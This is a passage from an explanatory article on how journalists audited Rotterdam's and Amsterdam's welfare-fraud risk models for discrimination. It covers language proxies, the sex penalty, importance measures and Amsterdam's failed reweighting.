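About 20 inputs were about language. The reconstruction has separate columns for a person's spoken language, written Dutch, completion of the city's language requirement, days since that requirement, messages about proficiency assessments, and meetings about exemptions. Rotterdam's model had no column for ethnicity, but the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin.

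The journalists made two copies of the data. They set all the language columns to values typical of poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. They counted a person as flagged if their score would have been in the top 10% of the original data. The model flagged nearly 2.22 times as many people in the poor-Dutch copy.

No single language column had that much effect. The language requirement had the largest, and changing it alone from "passed 720 days ago" to "not passed" made the model flag a little over 1.5 times as many people.

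Separate bars would understate the effect of language for the same reason they hid the neighbourhood in Version B of the lending model. When an analyst shuffles one language column, about 19 others still describe the person's Dutch correctly. If 20 identical columns shared the residence index's weight equally, each would have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.04 and a permutation importance of 0.005, far below the debt ratio's 0.32. Rotterdam's language columns weren't identical, so their bars would have been less even, but the information was still spread among them.

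The cut-off adds to the problem. A small rise in score from one column pushes only the people just below the cut-off into the flagged group, but twenty small rises together can push in people from much further down.

The journalists also changed other linked columns together. They worked out more than 130 rules from the city's code and the data, such as the rule that a parent must have at least one child. So they changed "is a parent" and "number of children" in one step, and did the same with the nine yes-or-no columns for city districts.

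Some columns would have been hard to interpret even if their bars had been accurate. About half of the people had the code 0 for spoken language, and the city could not explain what the code meant. Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. Where a caseworker could write a comment, the software recorded 1 for any text and 0 for none. "Shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect on the score. A long bar for such a column would show that the presence of a comment affected the score, but not what the caseworkers thought.

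### A penalty that the raw gap understated

For each characteristic, the journalists compared real groups and also ran the change-one-input test on everyone in the data. The two comparisons often gave different answers:

| Comparison | Real groups | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | Almost 0.02 |
| Parents' share among the flagged, relative to an even share | 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
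| Flagging rate without the language requirement, relative to those who had passed | Almost 2 | More than 1.5 |

Parents were over-represented mainly because of factors associated with having children, such as having been in a long relationship. Parenthood itself had only a small effect.

For sex, by contrast, the raw gap in scores showed only about half of the model's penalty for being a woman. Entering the same people as women instead of men raised their average score by almost 0.02, but real women scored only 0.01 higher than real men. Women's other characteristics must therefore have lowered their scores by almost 0.01 relative to men's. Lighthouse Reports suggests that women may have had better Dutch.

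The journalists repeated the tests on synthetic data they had generated to resemble the training data. The raw comparison reversed, and the model flagged slightly more men than women. A check of flagging rates alone would have suggested that the model favoured women, but the isolated effect still went against them.

In the isolated test, the model flagged about 1.25 times as many people when it scored them as women, even though the difference in score was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many scores lie close together, so a small rise can move someone past thousands of others. In the article's example, a typical 30-year-old man ranks 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000th is the riskiest. Changing his sex moves him 4,542 places closer to an investigation, still short of the riskiest 10%, which begins at about 27,000th. Also adding two children, the end of a long relationship and trouble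 paying bills moves him to 28,717th.

These positions are approximate, because the journalists simulated the 30,000 scores from the average and spread that the city gave them. Each step's contribution also depends on the order of the steps, since one input's effect in a tree can depend on the others. The sex penalty, for example, averaged 0.018 for people with children and 0.022 for people without.

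An importance list has no entry for such combinations. The journalists examined them by building several profiles. When they gave everyone in the data the characteristics of a migrant mother in financial difficulty, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the characteristics of a single Dutch man with the opposite traits.

### What the Rotterdam tests left open

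The missing outcomes were the most serious limitation. Without them, the journalists could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether women broke the rules more often or whether the model wrongly flagged more of them. Even with outcomes, they might not have been able to tell, because recorded violations depend partly on whom the city chose to investigate.

The training data also differed from the people the city scored. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% in a random sample, and their scores tended to be higher. The cut-off for the top 10% was therefore too high for the real population. When given the migrant mother's characteristics, just over 26% of people became high-risk with the original cut-off, compared with nearly 50% with an estimate of the real one. The direction of the differences is more reliable than their exact size.

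Changing inputs can create unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The 130 rules removed the impossible combinations but not all of the strange ones. The synthetic data mostly gave similar results, which suggests that the findings didn't depend on these particular 12,707 people. The similar results are weaker evidence that strange combinations didn't affect the findings, because the journalists altered the synthetic records in the same way.

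The results also describe only the model that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, though 70% of the inputs in this version were also in the 2017 and 2018 version.

### Rotterdam's response

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. That year the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* that a column for low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results. The city later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also struggle to read and write.

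The Dutch government keeps a public Algorithm Register. According to Rotterdam's entry, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city tried to develop a better model but stopped because it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin.

Removing columns may not have been enough. Versluis (2025), in *The Mathematical Validation of AI*, trained similar models on synthetic Rotterdam data and found that cutting inputs tended to move bias between groups instead of reducing it. For one migrant-worker profile, the excess share in the top 10% rose from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points when Versluis cut the inputs to 156. It fell back to 3.8 points after the inputs most closely linked to over-representation were removed. The data had no real fraud outcomes, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened in Rotterdam.

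### Amsterdam's fifteen inputs

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed a closer look, with fewer investigations and less bias than the city's caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's Algorithm Register entry for the model, Smart Check used information about applicants' addresses, housing, income, assets and previous benefits.

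The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a score by adding up a separate curve for each input and sometimes for pairs of inputs. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. Anyone with access to the curves can see how a given income or housing situation changes the score, which isn't possible with Rotterdam's 500 trees.

An importance graph would have been easy to produce for a model of this type, but neither the register entry nor the methodology Lighthouse Reports published on Amsterdam gives importance figures for the 15 inputs. Such a graph would have had no bar for sex or nationality, which might have reassured readers.

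The outcomes were less reassuring. Amsterdam couldn't legally share individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. For the original model, the results by nationality were:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.9% | 25.9% |
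| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as meriting investigation. Because these rates differ so much, the city had to choose which measures to equalise. The labels are also open to dispute, because the city admitted that its staff had to interpret what counted as worth investigating.

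Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. By this measure, the original model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30% more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The caseworkers had also been biased, but in different ways. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

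### The bias that changed direction

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among past applications that had merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. It did the reverse among applications that had not merited investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and the outcome, so inputs that stood in for nationality were less useful for predicting the outcome when the model was retrained.

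On the city's test data, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew.

Amsterdam then used the reweighted model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not noticeably better at finding applications that merited investigation. The city shelved it that November. The register entry lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

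Lighthouse Reports could not determine why the bias reversed. A cut-off that was too low could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the errors shifted from one group to another. The applicants may have changed, or the staff may have judged their applications differently. Chance could also have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. The methodology gives no confidence interval for the 22%.

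The totals have weaknesses. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some of its figures for the reweighted model differ slightly from those in its bias report. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

### What an importance list could contribute

In Rotterdam, the list gave the journalists an early reason to investigate age, and it is still useful for checking official statements. According to the city's register entry, the algorithm did not process information that could lead directly to discrimination, "such as nationality, age or health status". Age was the most important input in the model that the journalists examined, and the reconstruction also has columns for physical and psychological problems. The city's statement may refer to the improved model that it later abandoned, but the entry is for the model used from 2017.

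The list was a poor guide to which inputs were unacceptable. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, an independent commission's advice, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) assessed 17 of Rotterdam's inputs for use in selecting people for review. They accepted age, the input with the longest bar, under strict conditions, but rejected sex, which had a much smaller effect, as well as postcode, low literacy and number of children. Accepting age in principle does not justify using it in a model that learned about young people from 52 examples.

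The journalists needed the trained model or the data for every other Rotterdam finding. They had to change the language columns together to measure their joint effect, and change the sex column alone to find the full penalty. They had to count the training rows to see how few young people were included.

The published findings on Amsterdam's model did not use importance figures. A graph could have shown which of the 15 inputs changed scores most, and the city could then have tested whether those inputs were proxies for nationality. The graph could not have shown who was wrongly flagged, because that depends on the outcome of each application. It also would have given little warning of the reversal, because the pilot used the same model, with the same curves, that had looked fair in testing. Amsterdam discovered the problem by checking the results for each group again once the model was in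 use.
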